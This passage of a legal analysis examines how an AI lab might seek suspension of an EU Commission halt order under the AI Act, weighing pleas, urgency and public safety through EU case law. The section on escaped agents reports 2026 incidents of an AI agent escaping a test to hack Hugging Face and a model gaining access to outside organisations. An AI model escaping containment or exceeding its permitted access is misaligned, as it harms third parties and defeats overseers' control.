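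The leading ruling on the exception for public contracts is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court of 23 April 2015* (2015) in *Commission v Vanbreda*, which the President recalled in *equensWorldline*. In January 2014 the Commission rejected a bid by Vanbreda, an insurance broker, to arrange cover for EU buildings, and chose a cheaper bid from Marsh. Vanbreda argued that Marsh's bid broke a tender rule on the joint liability of insurers. In December 2014 the President of the General Court suspended the decision. He accepted that Vanbreda stood to lose only money, but he found its prima facie case so serious that he did not require irreparable damage.

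On appeal, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice accepted the principle but limited its use. A losing bidder's damage is almost always financial, so the ordinary rule would make it "practically impossible" for the bidder to obtain a suspension. However, the EU's procurement directive requires governments to offer bidders interim protection only until the contract is signed. The Vice-President therefore relaxed the rule only for bidders who apply before signature, as long as the authority has observed a ten-day standstill period and the bidder had enough information to sue during that period. The Commission signed with Marsh on 27 February 2014 and Vanbreda did not apply until 28 March, so the Vice-President cancelled the suspension.

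A lab could argue that it faces the same problem as a losing bidder, because if it can financially survive the halt and money can compensate it for its losses, it will never obtain a suspension, however unlawful the order. But this argument applies to almost every solvent company that challenges an EU decision, so accepting it would largely abolish the requirement of irreparable damage. The Vice-President also relied on a directive that specifically provided for interim protection, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

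The lab could also try to rely on the rare exception that relaxes the urgency requirement for decisions that lack even the appearance of legality. It would need to show a defect in the substance of the order. In a state-aid case, the EU judge refused to relax the requirement for a decision that the applicant called manifestly illegal, because all the applicant's arguments concerned missing reasons, and a badly explained decision may still be correct.

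### No power to order interim measures

The lab's most promising plea against an order under Article 5(3) of the Commission's implementing regulation is that the Commission had no power to make it. The argument has four steps:

1. The Commission has only the powers that the EU treaties and legislation give it.
2. The AI Act does not give it a power to order interim measures against model providers.
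3. An implementing regulation cannot add a power that the Act lacks.
4. Article 5(3) is therefore invalid, and any order that depends on it is unlawful.

The European Commission would not contest the first step. On the second, the lab would start with the provisions the Commission cited as the basis for its regulation. Article 92(6) of the AI Act lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluating models, and Article 101(6) lets it set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. Article 1 of the regulation describes its subject in the same two categories, and none of the regulation's six recitals explains why the Commission needed an emergency power.

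The lab would then argue from other EU laws that the legislators evidently knew how to create an emergency power and did not create the one this halt order requires. The Commission can order interim measures under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 in competition cases and under Article 70 of the DSA. In competition law, it had imposed no interim measures since 2001 when Vesterdorf wrote *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* (2019). The AI Act itself lets national authorities impose provisional bans.

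The third step depends on Article 291 TFEU, under which EU legislation can give the Commission power to implement it. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Parliament challenged the Commission's rules for EURES, a network that helps people find jobs in other member states. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an implementing act may provide further detail if it respects the general aims of the legislation and is necessary or appropriate for implementing it, but may not amend or supplement the legislation, even in minor respects. The case note *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers* cites the judgment for the rule against amendment. The lab should admit, however, that the Commission won, because the Court regarded the EURES rules as mere detail.

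*Parliament v Council* (2012) is closer to a halt order. The Council had adopted implementing rules that allowed border guards patrolling the EU's sea borders to stop, search and seize ships. The Court annulled the rules, holding that such powers involve political choices and can interfere so much with fundamental rights that the EU legislature must decide on them. A power to take a company's main product off the market also looks like more than a detail, although searching people is a more serious intrusion.

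#### The Commission's reply

The Commission would mainly dispute the second step. It would argue that Article 93 already lets it keep a model off the market, and that Article 5(3) merely explains how it uses this power in an emergency. The regulation's second recital supports this argument, since it refers to the Commission's ability to "request measures" before it opens proceedings.

The lab has a good answer in the regulation. Article 5(2) already preserves the Commission's powers under the relevant section of the Act, including Article 93, before proceedings open, so Article 5(3) would be superfluous if it only repeated this. Article 5(3) also allows the Commission to act on a prima facie finding of infringement, a phrase that Article 93 does not contain.

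The Commission's second reply would be that the power is implied. In *Camera Care*, a camera dealer in the United Kingdom wanted the Commission to make Hasselblad resume supplies while it investigated. The competition regulation of 1962 did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that it gave the Commission the power to take those that were indispensable. The 2024 legislation might likewise include an interim power that it does not mention.

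The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the absence of interim powers from a 1962 law meant little because the practice of writing them into EU laws was not yet established, but it was by 2024, so leaving the power out looks more deliberate. Second, under *Camera Care*, interim measures had to be temporary and limited to what the situation required, and the Commission had to respect the procedural safeguards of the 1962 regulation, including the right to be heard. If the Commission relied on the case to defend an open-ended order made without a hearing, that would strengthen the lab's other pleas.

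The Commission could add that a committee of member states' representatives gave a favourable opinion on the regulation. But that opinion is a normal step in adopting implementing acts and cannot widen the power the legislators granted.

#### Getting the argument before the court

The Commission published the regulation on 21 July 2026, and the time limit for challenging it directly expired in mid-October. But under Article 277 TFEU, a company that challenges a decision based on the regulation can still raise a plea of illegality against the regulation itself.

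Amazon used the same route with more difficulty. The advertising rule it attacked was not the legal basis of the decision that designated its shop, so the Commission argued that the plea was inadmissible. The Vice-President thought the Commission might be right, but he treated whether the rule and the decision had the necessary link as another complex question for the main action. A lab would not have this problem, because Article 5(3) would be the stated legal basis of the order against it.

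The plea is therefore very likely to establish a prima facie case. It is hard to distinguish adding detail to a law from supplementing it, and at this stage that difficulty helps the applicant. The plea's chances of succeeding in the final judgment are perhaps about even.

The Commission could make the plea much less useful by citing Article 93 as well as Article 5(3) as the order's legal basis. If the order met the conditions of Article 93, it could survive even if Article 5(3) were invalid. The lab would also have to explain why Article 93 did not support the order.

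### Research and testing outside the AI Act

If the lab has never released the model, it could argue that the AI Act does not apply at all. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This argument would rarely help a commercial lab, which normally intends to sell the model or something built from it.

Article 2(8), which exempts work done before a model reaches the market or enters service, is more useful to the lab. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The lab would argue that Articles 93 and 5(3) therefore do not yet cover an unreleased model.

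The Commission could respond by citing Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' "development", sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if these duties began only at release. The duty to notify the Commission of some models before release also fits the reading that Article 55 applies earlier.

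The text supports both readings. A judge deciding within weeks could hardly settle which is correct, so this plea too should establish a prima facie case where the order concerns an unreleased model.

#### The dispute over escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the resulting legal dispute in October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU's AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays his view that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has entered service.

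An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The official's argument fits poorly with the wording of the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a business. Nobody supplies an agent to anyone when it breaks into another company's servers, even though the break-in affects the market.

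Article 2(8) gives the Commission a somewhat better argument, because its exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent on the open internet is in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit this definition well.

The Commission's most promising argument rests on the duty to assess risks. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the planned investigations who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The infringement would then be the lab's poor preparation, with the escape as evidence. Constantin notes that the Commission's first requests for information cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The argument is strongest if the escaped model was a further version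 of one the lab already sold in Europe.

Gianmarco Gori, the researcher who described the Act to Soares as product legislation, drew a comparison with the EU's rules on liability for defective products. Under those rules, a company can defend itself by arguing that it never meant the product to leave its hands. Gori said the question for AI is whether it is enough for a company to say that nobody wanted the accident, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

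This plea has two fairly clear limits. A lab would probably fail if it argued that the Act doesn't cover agents at all, because the European Commission considers the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to include them. The plea is also almost useless against an order to stop selling a model already on the EU market. Few lawyers would disagree with Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act and told Soares that the AI Office can "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market".

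The official's remark could even help a lab if the Commission had stopped its ordinary training run even though no escape had occurred. An anonymous comment to a journalist does not bind the Commission, but the lab could cite it as a sign that the legal position is unsettled.

### No hearing and thin reasons

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them. It also gives them access to their file and requires the institution to give reasons. Article 47 adds the right to an effective remedy in court, but a lab can make little use of that right if it does not know why the Commission ordered the halt.

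Under the implementing regulation, these safeguards apply late in the process. The Commission may not grant access to the file until it has sent its preliminary findings in fining proceedings, so a lab could lose its model to an interim measure before seeing any of the evidence.

The Commission would rely on the exception for urgent cases in the market-surveillance rules. It could also cite *RT France v Council* (2022). In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council banned the Russian state broadcaster RT from broadcasting in the EU without first hearing its French company. The General Court upheld the ban because the exceptional urgency justified acting without a prior hearing, and it found that a hearing would not have changed the outcome.

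How easily the Commission can justify a halt without first consulting the lab depends on what happened before the halt. If a model started attacking hospitals on a Sunday, the judge would probably excuse the Commission for not consulting the lab until Tuesday. If the AI Office had been exchanging documents with the lab since August, the Commission would have difficulty explaining why it could not give the lab two days to comment.

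The lab could also use the Commission's own argument from the Amazon case against it. In that case, the President of the General Court let Amazon make a long additional submission and did not let the Commission answer it. The Commission appealed, arguing that urgency did not justify denying it a reply, since it could have responded very quickly. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the President had breached the Commission's right to be heard. He noted that this right applies to any procedure in which an EU institution may adopt a decision that perceptibly affects someone's interests.

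Failure to hear the lab does not automatically make the decision unlawful. The lab must show that a hearing might have changed the outcome, so it should say exactly what it would have told the Commission. For example, it might have explained that it had already disabled the dangerous feature, or that the AI Office had tested an old version of the model.

The complaint that the order gives too few reasons is usually weaker. The Commission does not have to answer every argument. The decision need only set out the decisive facts and legal considerations, so that the lab can defend itself and the court can review the decision. The Commission would also argue that the lab knows its own model better than anyone and can understand a short explanation. The complaint would be serious if the order merely repeated the words of Article 5(3), or if the Commission withheld the test results for security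 reasons without summarising them.

A suspension won on either procedural plea might last only a few weeks, because the Commission can hear the lab, write a fuller explanation and adopt the same order again.

### Disproportionate interference with the lab's business

Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and a ban on selling or training a model limits that freedom. Under Article 52(1), a limit is lawful only if it is provided for by law, respects the essence of the freedom, and is necessary for a legitimate aim. The Commission must also choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve the aim.

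The lab's better argument is that a milder order would have been enough, since a court is unlikely to accept that safety is not a legitimate aim. The Commission could have cut the model's internet access, limited it to vetted customers, or required more monitoring while outside experts tested it. The argument is stronger if the order has no end date, because the Commission would then have to justify keeping the model off the market even after the lab had fixed the problem.

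The Commission's main defence would be the precautionary principle, which the EU courts treat as a general principle. It lets authorities act against potential risks to public health, safety or the environment before science has established how serious they are. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), for example, the Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because bacteria that became resistant to it might make human infections harder to treat. The court upheld the ban even though the scientific evidence was incomplete and the EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate danger.

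*Pfizer* also bars an authority from acting on a purely hypothetical risk and requires a scientific risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. On complex scientific questions, the court mainly checks whether the authority made a manifest error and does not choose between the experts.

A lab could cite *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018), in which the General Court largely annulled EU restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide the Commission considered dangerous to bees. The Commission had not compared the consequences of the restrictions with those of doing nothing. A lab might find a similar gap after an emergency halt, because the AI Office would have had a few days, a small staff and perhaps no written analysis of how the halt would affect hospitals or companies that depend on the model. The Commission would answer that how thorough the analysis must be depends on how urgent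 the danger is, and that it can complete the analysis later.

Nobody appears to have asked an EU court to apply the precautionary principle to an AI model. A court would probably apply it, since the principle extends to safety, but the evidence would be less familiar than in a pesticide case. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of advanced models must address. Two years earlier, a lab could have called loss of control hypothetical. After the agent escapes of 2026, it would have to argue that those incidents are weak evidence about the model covered by the order.

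In a final judgment, the Commission would probably win on proportionality unless its order was careless, but an applicant can more easily rely on proportionality in a request for suspension. In the Amazon case, the Vice-President reasoned that to judge necessity, the court would have to compare the rule's benefits, the severity of the interference and the possible alternatives, and that this comparison belonged in the main action.

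### Which plea to use against which order

| Order | Strongest plea | Next strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(3) measure against a released model | No power | No hearing | Outside the AI Act |
| Article 5(3) measure against an unreleased model | Outside the AI Act | No power | Thin reasons |
| Article 93 measure against a released model | No hearing, if the Commission skipped it | Disproportionate | Outside the AI Act |
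| Article 122 regulation | No power | Disproportionate | No hearing |
| Article 79 measure by a national authority | No hearing, if the authority skipped it | Disproportionate | No power |

For an unreleased model, the first question is whether the Act applies, because if it does not, the Commission cannot fix the halt order by citing Article 93 instead of Article 5(3).

A recall under Article 93 would be the hardest Commission order to challenge, especially if the AI Office had tested the model, heard the lab and considered milder measures. The lab would then have to rely almost entirely on proportionality. It might still establish a prima facie case, but probably not one strong enough to help much with urgency or the balance of interests.

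An applicant challenging an Article 122 regulation for lack of power would argue that the Council had used an economic power to address a safety problem, and so avoided a vote in the Parliament. The Council would reply that the "economic situation" in Article 122 can include the effects of other crises, since it also used the article to finance emergency support during the COVID-19 pandemic. A complaint that the applicant was not heard would probably fail, because the Charter's right to be heard applies to individual measures, not general legislation.

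National courts apply their own tests to national orders. If the challenge is really to an EU act behind the order, the court must have serious doubts about that act's validity to grant relief, which sounds stricter than the General Court's standard. The best plea against a police order depends mostly on national police law.

The prima facie case is probably the easiest of the three tests for a lab to meet. The lab needs only one arguable plea, and most of the relevant provisions are new, ambiguous or both. The Commission would have to persuade the judge that every plea fails at first sight, which would happen mainly if the lab's application were poorly drafted.

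Given the 25-page limit, a lab should probably argue two or three pleas in full. It should lead with a defect that the Commission cannot cure by adopting the order again. Against an Article 5(3) order, it should start with the lack of power to adopt the order or the scope of the Act, and use the lack of a hearing as support.

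## The second test: urgency and damage that money cannot repair

A lab with a prima facie case must also show urgency by proving that the halt would cause it serious and irreparable damage. Most requests fail this test. Damage is irreparable if neither annulling the halt nor later compensation would restore the lab to the position it would otherwise have been in. A €500 million loss would seem serious to most people, but the EU could repay it, so the court would normally leave the halt in force.

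### What the applicant must prove

Whether damage is serious depends on the size of the company. The Court of First Instance (2007), now the General Court, announced in December that its President had refused to suspend decisions taking four pesticides off the market. The manufacturers, including Cheminova and Dow AgroSciences, belonged to worldwide groups, and the President did not consider the losses they claimed serious because they came to less than 1% of group turnover.

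The damage must also be probable enough. The applicant need not show that the damage is certain, but must prove the facts that make it likely. The General Court's *Annual Report 2009* describes three applicants who lost because they presented "worst-case scenarios" instead of documents showing what would probably happen. Intel also lost that year. It feared that the Commission would eventually adopt an unfavourable decision in breach of Intel's rights of defence. The court's President answered that this decision might never come, and that Intel could challenge it if it did.

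The contested act must be the cause of the damage. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told the President of the General Court that new EU rules would hold back a planned venture. The President replied that the venture might face obstacles other than regulation, and pointed to its record in countries without comparable rules. If a lab was losing customers to a better model before the halt, the Commission would make the same point.

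The applicant can rely only on its own damage. In the 2007 pesticide cases, companies that sold the products had joined the manufacturers' requests. The Court of First Instance's *Annual Report 2007* notes that the President disregarded the sellers' losses because the sellers had no right to bring the main action. If a halt deprived a hospital of its diagnostic model, the lab could raise the hospital's problem when the judge balanced the interests, but not to prove urgency.

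Finally, the damage must not be the applicant's own doing, which includes damage it could easily have avoided. ByteDance could have asked the Commission to suspend some of its new duties on the ground that they threatened the viability of its European business, and the President counted its failure to ask against it. A lab that turned down a milder restriction offering the same safety would probably have trouble meeting this condition.

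### Why lost money usually does not count

The EU courts treat financial loss as reparable because a company that wins its case can sue the EU for damages under Articles 268 and 340 TFEU. The possibility of such a lawsuit is generally enough, and the judge does not ask whether it would succeed. Success is difficult because the company must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and a halt order could be unlawful without being that serious a breach.

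The case of Schneider Electric, a French electrical equipment maker, suggests that the courts may be too confident about compensation. The Commission blocked Schneider's merger with its competitor Legrand, and in 2002 the Court of First Instance annulled that decision. Schneider then sued for damages. In July 2007 the same court refused to compensate it for the lost chance of having the merger approved, because the value of that chance depended on too many uncertain factors. It awarded Schneider the cost of taking part in the renewed investigation and two thirds of its loss from having to sell Legrand more cheaply. The Court of Justice later struck out the compensation for the cheaper sale.

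A lab could face the same problem if a halt destroyed its chance of releasing a model first. A judge might refuse to suspend the halt because money could repair the damage, only for the lab to be denied compensation later because nobody could calculate the loss. The lab should raise this risk explicitly, because damage that cannot be quantified even after it has happened may count as serious and irreparable.

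The Commission would reply with cases about public tenders, in which the General Court has held that even a lost chance of winning a contract has economic value. But a tender has a known price and a limited number of bidders. The value of finishing a model first is harder to calculate, so Schneider's case seems the closer comparison.

Otherwise, financial loss counts if the applicant would probably become insolvent before the final judgment, or if it would lose a substantial part of its market share and could not win it back. In both cases, the judge considers the applicant's size and turnover and the resources of the group it belongs to.

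IMS, a small manufacturer of machine parts, benefited from the first exception in June 2007. The Commission had approved a French ban on certain machines, and the President suspended that approval because it could have put IMS out of business. IMS made a narrow range of specialised products and owed banks a lot of money. The President treated its particularly serious prima facie case as a further reason to accept urgency.

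### Microsoft, ByteDance and the missing figures

In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft more than €497 million for abusing its dominant position. It also ordered the company to give competitors the technical specifications their servers needed to work with Windows, and to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft asked the Court of First Instance to suspend both orders. The court's President found a prima facie case against each order but rejected every claim of serious and irreparable damage (Court of First Instance, 2004).

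Microsoft's best argument was that disclosing its specifications would permanently end their secrecy. The President accepted that competitors could not unlearn the specifications if Microsoft later won, and that the value of the knowledge would be hard to calculate. But he also asked what damage would follow. Microsoft's licences could forbid competitors to use the specifications after an annulment, and an independent expert could check their code. Microsoft had already agreed to share the same information with Sun Microsystems. Competitors would probably need years to turn the specifications into products.

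The financial evidence was also weak. Microsoft said its protocols had cost tens of millions of dollars but gave no proof, and the President added that such a sum could not be serious for a company with annual turnover of about €30.7 billion. Microsoft also said that the market would change irreversibly, but it identified no obstacle to regaining lost customers.

Nearly twenty years later, ByteDance made some of the same mistakes. In September 2023 the Commission designated it a gatekeeper, a platform with special duties under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance asked the court to suspend two of these duties. One required it to give the Commission an audited description of how TikTok profiles its users and to publish an overview. The other limited how it could combine user data. ByteDance said this limit would cripple a new venture, which the public version of the order does not identify.

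On the first duty, the President noted that ByteDance would write the overview itself and could leave out its business secrets. The company had not said what the secret information was or why it was valuable. On the second duty, the rule allowed ByteDance to combine the data if users consented, and ByteDance had no evidence of how many would refuse.

ByteDance called the threat to its venture potentially "existential" but supplied "practically no figures". It argued that its loss was impossible to quantify, but undermined this argument by submitting an estimate. It also failed to show that it could not make up the delay later, or that a competitor would take over the market before the court ruled. The court had agreed to expedite the main action, which shortened the period in which any damage could occur. ByteDance lost the case eight months after it sued, as the General Court announced in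 *Digital Markets Act* (2024).

The test is no easier for governments. In *Spain v Commission*, a dispute over international coach and bus services, the General Court (2025) refused suspension in October 2025 for lack of urgency. The official headnotes mention financial loss that compensation could later cover, and damage that depended on uncertain future events.

### Two pesticide makers that won

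In July 2007, the President suspended two limits on the EU's approval of Du Pont's fungicide flusilazole, even though Du Pont belonged to a large group. According to AgriBusiness Global's *EU*, the approval lasted 18 months instead of the usual ten years and covered only certain crops.

He found a serious risk that Du Pont would lose market share irreversibly. He accepted that money might compensate for this, but refused to judge how serious the loss was only by the book value of the business or its share of the group's value. Du Pont had sold flusilazole for more than 20 years, with authorisations for many uses in several member states, and a ban could have damaged the reputation of its products.

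Even after that ruling, the President refused in March 2008 to suspend the EU's withdrawal of approval for methomyl, another Du Pont pesticide. AgroPages reported that the loss was less than 1% of the group's annual turnover. The President said that winning back customers might be "quite onerous" but did not appear impossible.

The other success came in April 2009, during the financial crisis, when the Court of First Instance (2009) granted United Phosphorus interim relief against a decision that kept the weedkiller napropamide off the list of approved substances. It was the only suspension the court granted that year, out of 20 requests for interim relief that it closed. In 2007 and 2008 the President had refused six similar requests over other substances.

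United Phosphorus had several facts in its favour that the earlier applicants lacked:

- The crisis had wiped out much of its group's value, which made the loss more serious.
- It had applied again for approval under a faster procedure, which could end only a few months after the product had to leave the market.
- It would probably have had no supplier of napropamide when it was ready to return.

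The President said he did not have to apply the conditions for urgency "mechanically and rigidly". He thought it unreasonable to force a product off the market when the Commission might well authorise it again within months.

Both companies were defending established products, and each could explain why returning to the market would be difficult. United Phosphorus could point to a missing supplier, a concrete obstacle of the kind that Microsoft had failed to identify. An AI lab could not assume that the same arguments would work today, because pesticide makers have continued to lose on urgency, as in the General Court's *UPL Europe and Aceto Agricultural Chemicals v Commission* (2020), a dispute over chlorpropham.

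### Which of a lab's losses would count

#### Lost revenue and customers

Lost revenue is the easiest harm to prove but among the least useful to a lab seeking interim relief. Suppose an independent frontier lab has annual revenue of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. A 90-day ban on supplying its models there would cost it about €2 billion, or 5% of its annual revenue. That is well above the 1% that the pesticide makers' losses failed to reach, so the judge might call the loss serious. But the lab's accounts would show fairly exactly how much it had lost, and the EU could repay it.

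The lab would therefore try to show that its customers would not come back. This would be hard to prove for people who use a chatbot on their phones, since they can switch back in a minute. The lab would have a stronger argument with large companies. For example, a bank that had rebuilt its software around a competitor's model and signed a three-year contract might not return until after the final judgment. The lab would need the contracts, statements from the customers and an estimate of their share of the market, because losing a few large customers would not be enough.

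A lab would also find it harder than Du Pont did to rely on a long-standing reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and customers have since become used to changing models.

#### An interrupted training run

Labs regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so an interrupted run can usually resume from the latest one. The lab would lose the work done since that checkpoint and would keep paying for idle processors. These losses are financial and would be easy to calculate from the bills.

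The lab would have a stronger claim if it could not restart after winning. For example, its rental of a cluster of processors might end in March, with another customer due to take over in April and no comparable cluster available for a year. United Phosphorus had a similar problem, with no supplier when it was ready to return. The lab should submit the rental contract and written refusals from other data centre operators. It could not make this argument if it owned the processors.

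An order to cut the power at once could destroy work that the lab had not saved. The judge could prevent this by giving the lab a few hours to save the model and leave the rest of the order in force. If the lab had neglected to make checkpoints, the Commission would argue that the loss was the lab's own fault.

#### Departing staff

A lab might lose its best researchers to competitors that could still give them work. Losing a team that has worked together for years can do lasting harm, and money may not bring the team back.

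It would be difficult to prove that people would leave because of the halt. A chief executive's statement that morale was low would be among the weakest evidence. Resignation letters that mentioned the halt would be much better, as would job offers that competitors had made since it began. Even then, the Commission would argue that AI researchers often change employers, and that a rich lab could pay its staff to stay. Such payments would be another financial loss. The claim would be strongest for a small lab in which only two or three people understood an essential part of the system.

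#### Leaked secrets

Disclosure is the clearest example of damage that a later judgment cannot undo, as the President recognised in Microsoft's case. But a halt order does not by itself require disclosure. To rely on this kind of damage, the lab would need to identify a separate duty to disclose, such as a requirement to give outside testers access to the model's weights or to publish technical details of an incident.

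Having to give information only to the Commission would probably not be enough to show damage that money cannot repair. In *Bytedance*, the President saw no risk in a confidential report to officials who had a duty of professional secrecy, and Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a similar duty. The lab would also have to describe the secret precisely enough for the judge to assess its value. It could ask the court to keep those details out of the public version of the order, as ByteDance did.

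If the lab succeeded, the judge would have reason to suspend only the duty to disclose, which would protect the lab's secret but leave its training run halted.

#### A research lead

Labs probably worry most about losing time. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of its closest competitor when the Commission stops its research for 90 days. If the competitor continues at its usual pace and the lab can do nothing useful in the meantime, the lab's lead shrinks to about one month. Annulling the Commission's decision two years later would not restore the lost lead.

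In the closest precedent, the pharmaceutical company Nycomed asked for interim relief in 2009 because the European Medicines Agency had refused to process its application for a new medicine. It feared that another company would get a competing product authorised first. The President dismissed the request because Nycomed's medicine might never have received authorisation, and because the company had neither estimated the risk that a competitor would be first nor identified any that had already applied. A lab could avoid the second problem by naming its competitors and documenting how close they were, but it would find it harder to prove that its unfinished model would have succeeded.

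The lab could also cite the case of Beniamino Donnici, an Italian politician whose seat the European Parliament had cancelled. In November 2007 a judge suspended that decision, although the order went to appeal. The judge reasoned that Donnici could never get back the lost part of his term. The lab would say the same of lost research time. But a parliamentary term ends on a fixed date, whereas research can continue after a halt. The comparison would be stronger if the halt was about to make the lab miss an opportunity that would not recur, such as a ten-year government contract that would be awarded only once.

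Both the lab and the Commission could use rapid progress in AI to support their case. The faster the field moves, the more a competitor can improve in 90 days. A lab that uses its own models to write code and run experiments might also fall further behind if the halt delayed a model that would have sped up its later research. But when progress is fast, a lead also doesn't last as long. In Microsoft's case, the President discounted some of the damage from competing products because they would soon become obsolete. The Commission could similarly argue that competitors would have overtaken the lab's model before the final judgment even without a halt.

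To answer this, the lab would have to show that an early lead carries over from one model to the next. Its own records might help by showing how long its researchers took to complete similar experiments with successive models, and how often the lab kept its lead after a new release. Independent measurements would be more convincing to a judge, because the lab has an interest in exaggerating. The judge might call the damage hypothetical if the lab gave no figures, but reparable if it gave a precise sum. The lab could instead measure its lead in months and experiments, and explain why nobody could reliably convert those into euros.

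All this assumes that the halt stops research. If it only restricted supply in Europe, an American lab's researchers would lose little or no time, and the claim would fail because the order had not caused the damage. Even if the halt stopped a lab's research, a shrinking lead would probably not be enough without evidence that it would lead to a lasting loss of market share.

### A rich lab and a small lab under the same halt

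In this example, the Commission orders two labs to stop training and supplying their models for 90 days. The first belongs to a technology group with annual turnover of €200 billion. The second is an independent European company with six months of cash. It spends €10 million a month and earns €4 million, so its cash normally falls by €6 million a month. For simplicity, both labs keep paying all their costs and earn no revenue during the halt.

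| | Lab in a rich group | Small European lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | €80 billion, held by the group | €36 million |
| Revenue lost in 90 days | €900 million | €12 million |
| Loss as a share of annual turnover | 0.45% of the group's | 25% of its own |
| Position after the halt | Group barely affected | €6 million left, about one month of cash |

The rich lab has the weaker claim even though it loses 75 times as much money as the small lab. Its group can pay for the halt and sue for damages later, and the loss is a smaller share of turnover than the 1% that the President dismissed in the pesticide cases. If the small lab goes bankrupt, compensation might reach its creditors, but it would not restore the company, and nobody would be left to restart the research when the court annuls the order.

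However, the small lab would not win automatically, because on these figures it survives the halt itself. It would have to show what would happen next, using certified accounts, a cash forecast and written refusals from banks and investors. If half its customers stayed away, its remaining €6 million would last about three weeks. The Commission would argue that a company with six months of cash was already in danger, and that the halt was not the real cause of its problems. The lab could answer that without the halt it would still have had €18 million after three months, and more time to raise money.

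The Commission would also look closely at the lab's owners. In a 2009 case, the President took account of the economic links between Ziegler, a removals company, and around 100 closely connected companies with common interests. If a large technology company controlled the small lab, the judge would probably count that company's resources too. An ordinary minority investor should matter less, but the lab would be wise to show that it had asked the investor for money and been refused.

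An uncomfortable result of the group rule is that two labs could receive equally unlawful orders and only the poorer one could get its order suspended. The rule makes sense if interim relief exists to prevent damage that a later judgment cannot repair, since the rich lab will survive to collect compensation. That justification is weaker if, as Schneider found, the court may later refuse to compensate the most valuable part of the loss.

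The rich lab's best chance would therefore be the market-share exception. However large its losses, the lab would have to show, as Du Pont did, that the accounts understated them, and identify a specific obstacle to winning back its customers.

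## The third test: weighing the lab's loss against public safety

A lab that proves irreparable damage can still lose on the balance of interests. The judge compares the mistake of leaving in place a halt that the court later annuls with the mistake of suspending one that it later upholds. For the first, the judge asks whether the lab could return to the position it would have been in without the halt. For the second, the judge asks whether anyone could undo what happened during the suspension.

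If the judge leaves a halt in force for a year and the court then annuls it, the lab loses a year of research but can restart and sue for damages. If the judge suspends the halt and the lab's AI agents disable a hospital network before the court upholds the halt, the final judgment comes too late to protect the patients. Most judges would therefore rather keep a halt that is later annulled than suspend one that is later upheld.

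Harm to third parties cannot establish urgency, but it counts in this test. This allows the lab to cite harm to its customers, but it also allows the Commission to cite the risk to everyone the model might endanger.

### Mad cow disease and antibiotics in feed

On 20 March 1996, a committee of scientists advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. The scientists had no direct evidence of the cause but thought the most likely explanation was exposure to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Two days later, the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. On 27 March the Commission nevertheless banned exports of British cattle and beef to the whole world, with no end date.

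In *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v Commission* (1996), the United Kingdom asked the European Court of Justice to suspend the Commission's ban on its beef exports. The exports had been worth more than 840 million ecus (the unit that preceded the euro) in 1995. The United Kingdom put the possible loss at over 1.2 billion ecus a year and said that the BSE crisis immediately threatened some 55,000 jobs. Seven weeks later, thirteen judges refused the request. They accepted that part of the damage might be irreparable, although they doubted that the ban had caused it, because demand for beef had fallen a week before the ban. But they held that even if the United Kingdom had proved urgency, the balance would "on any view" favour the ban, because the human disease that BSE was suspected of causing was incurable and killed within months of diagnosis.

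The Commission's evidence was ten patients and a cautious expert opinion, which was enough for the Court to say that transmission to humans had "ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis". The Court also used the British government's own reaction as evidence. On the day of the scientists' statement, the government had banned the sale for human consumption of meat from cattle over 30 months old, so it could hardly call the information trivial.

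The authorities relied on a less definite risk in the case of Pfizer's antibiotic virginiamycin, which the Council banned from animal feed from July 1999. The Court of First Instance (1999) announced on 30 June that its President had refused to suspend the ban for Pfizer or for Alpharma, which made another of the banned antibiotics. Neither company showed urgency, partly because they could still sell outside the EU and the Council was due to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000. In weighing the interests, the President also found it "not impossible" that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to humans, with very serious consequences if they did. Under the precautionary principle, that possibility was enough to favour keeping the ban in place, as the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (1999) confirms.

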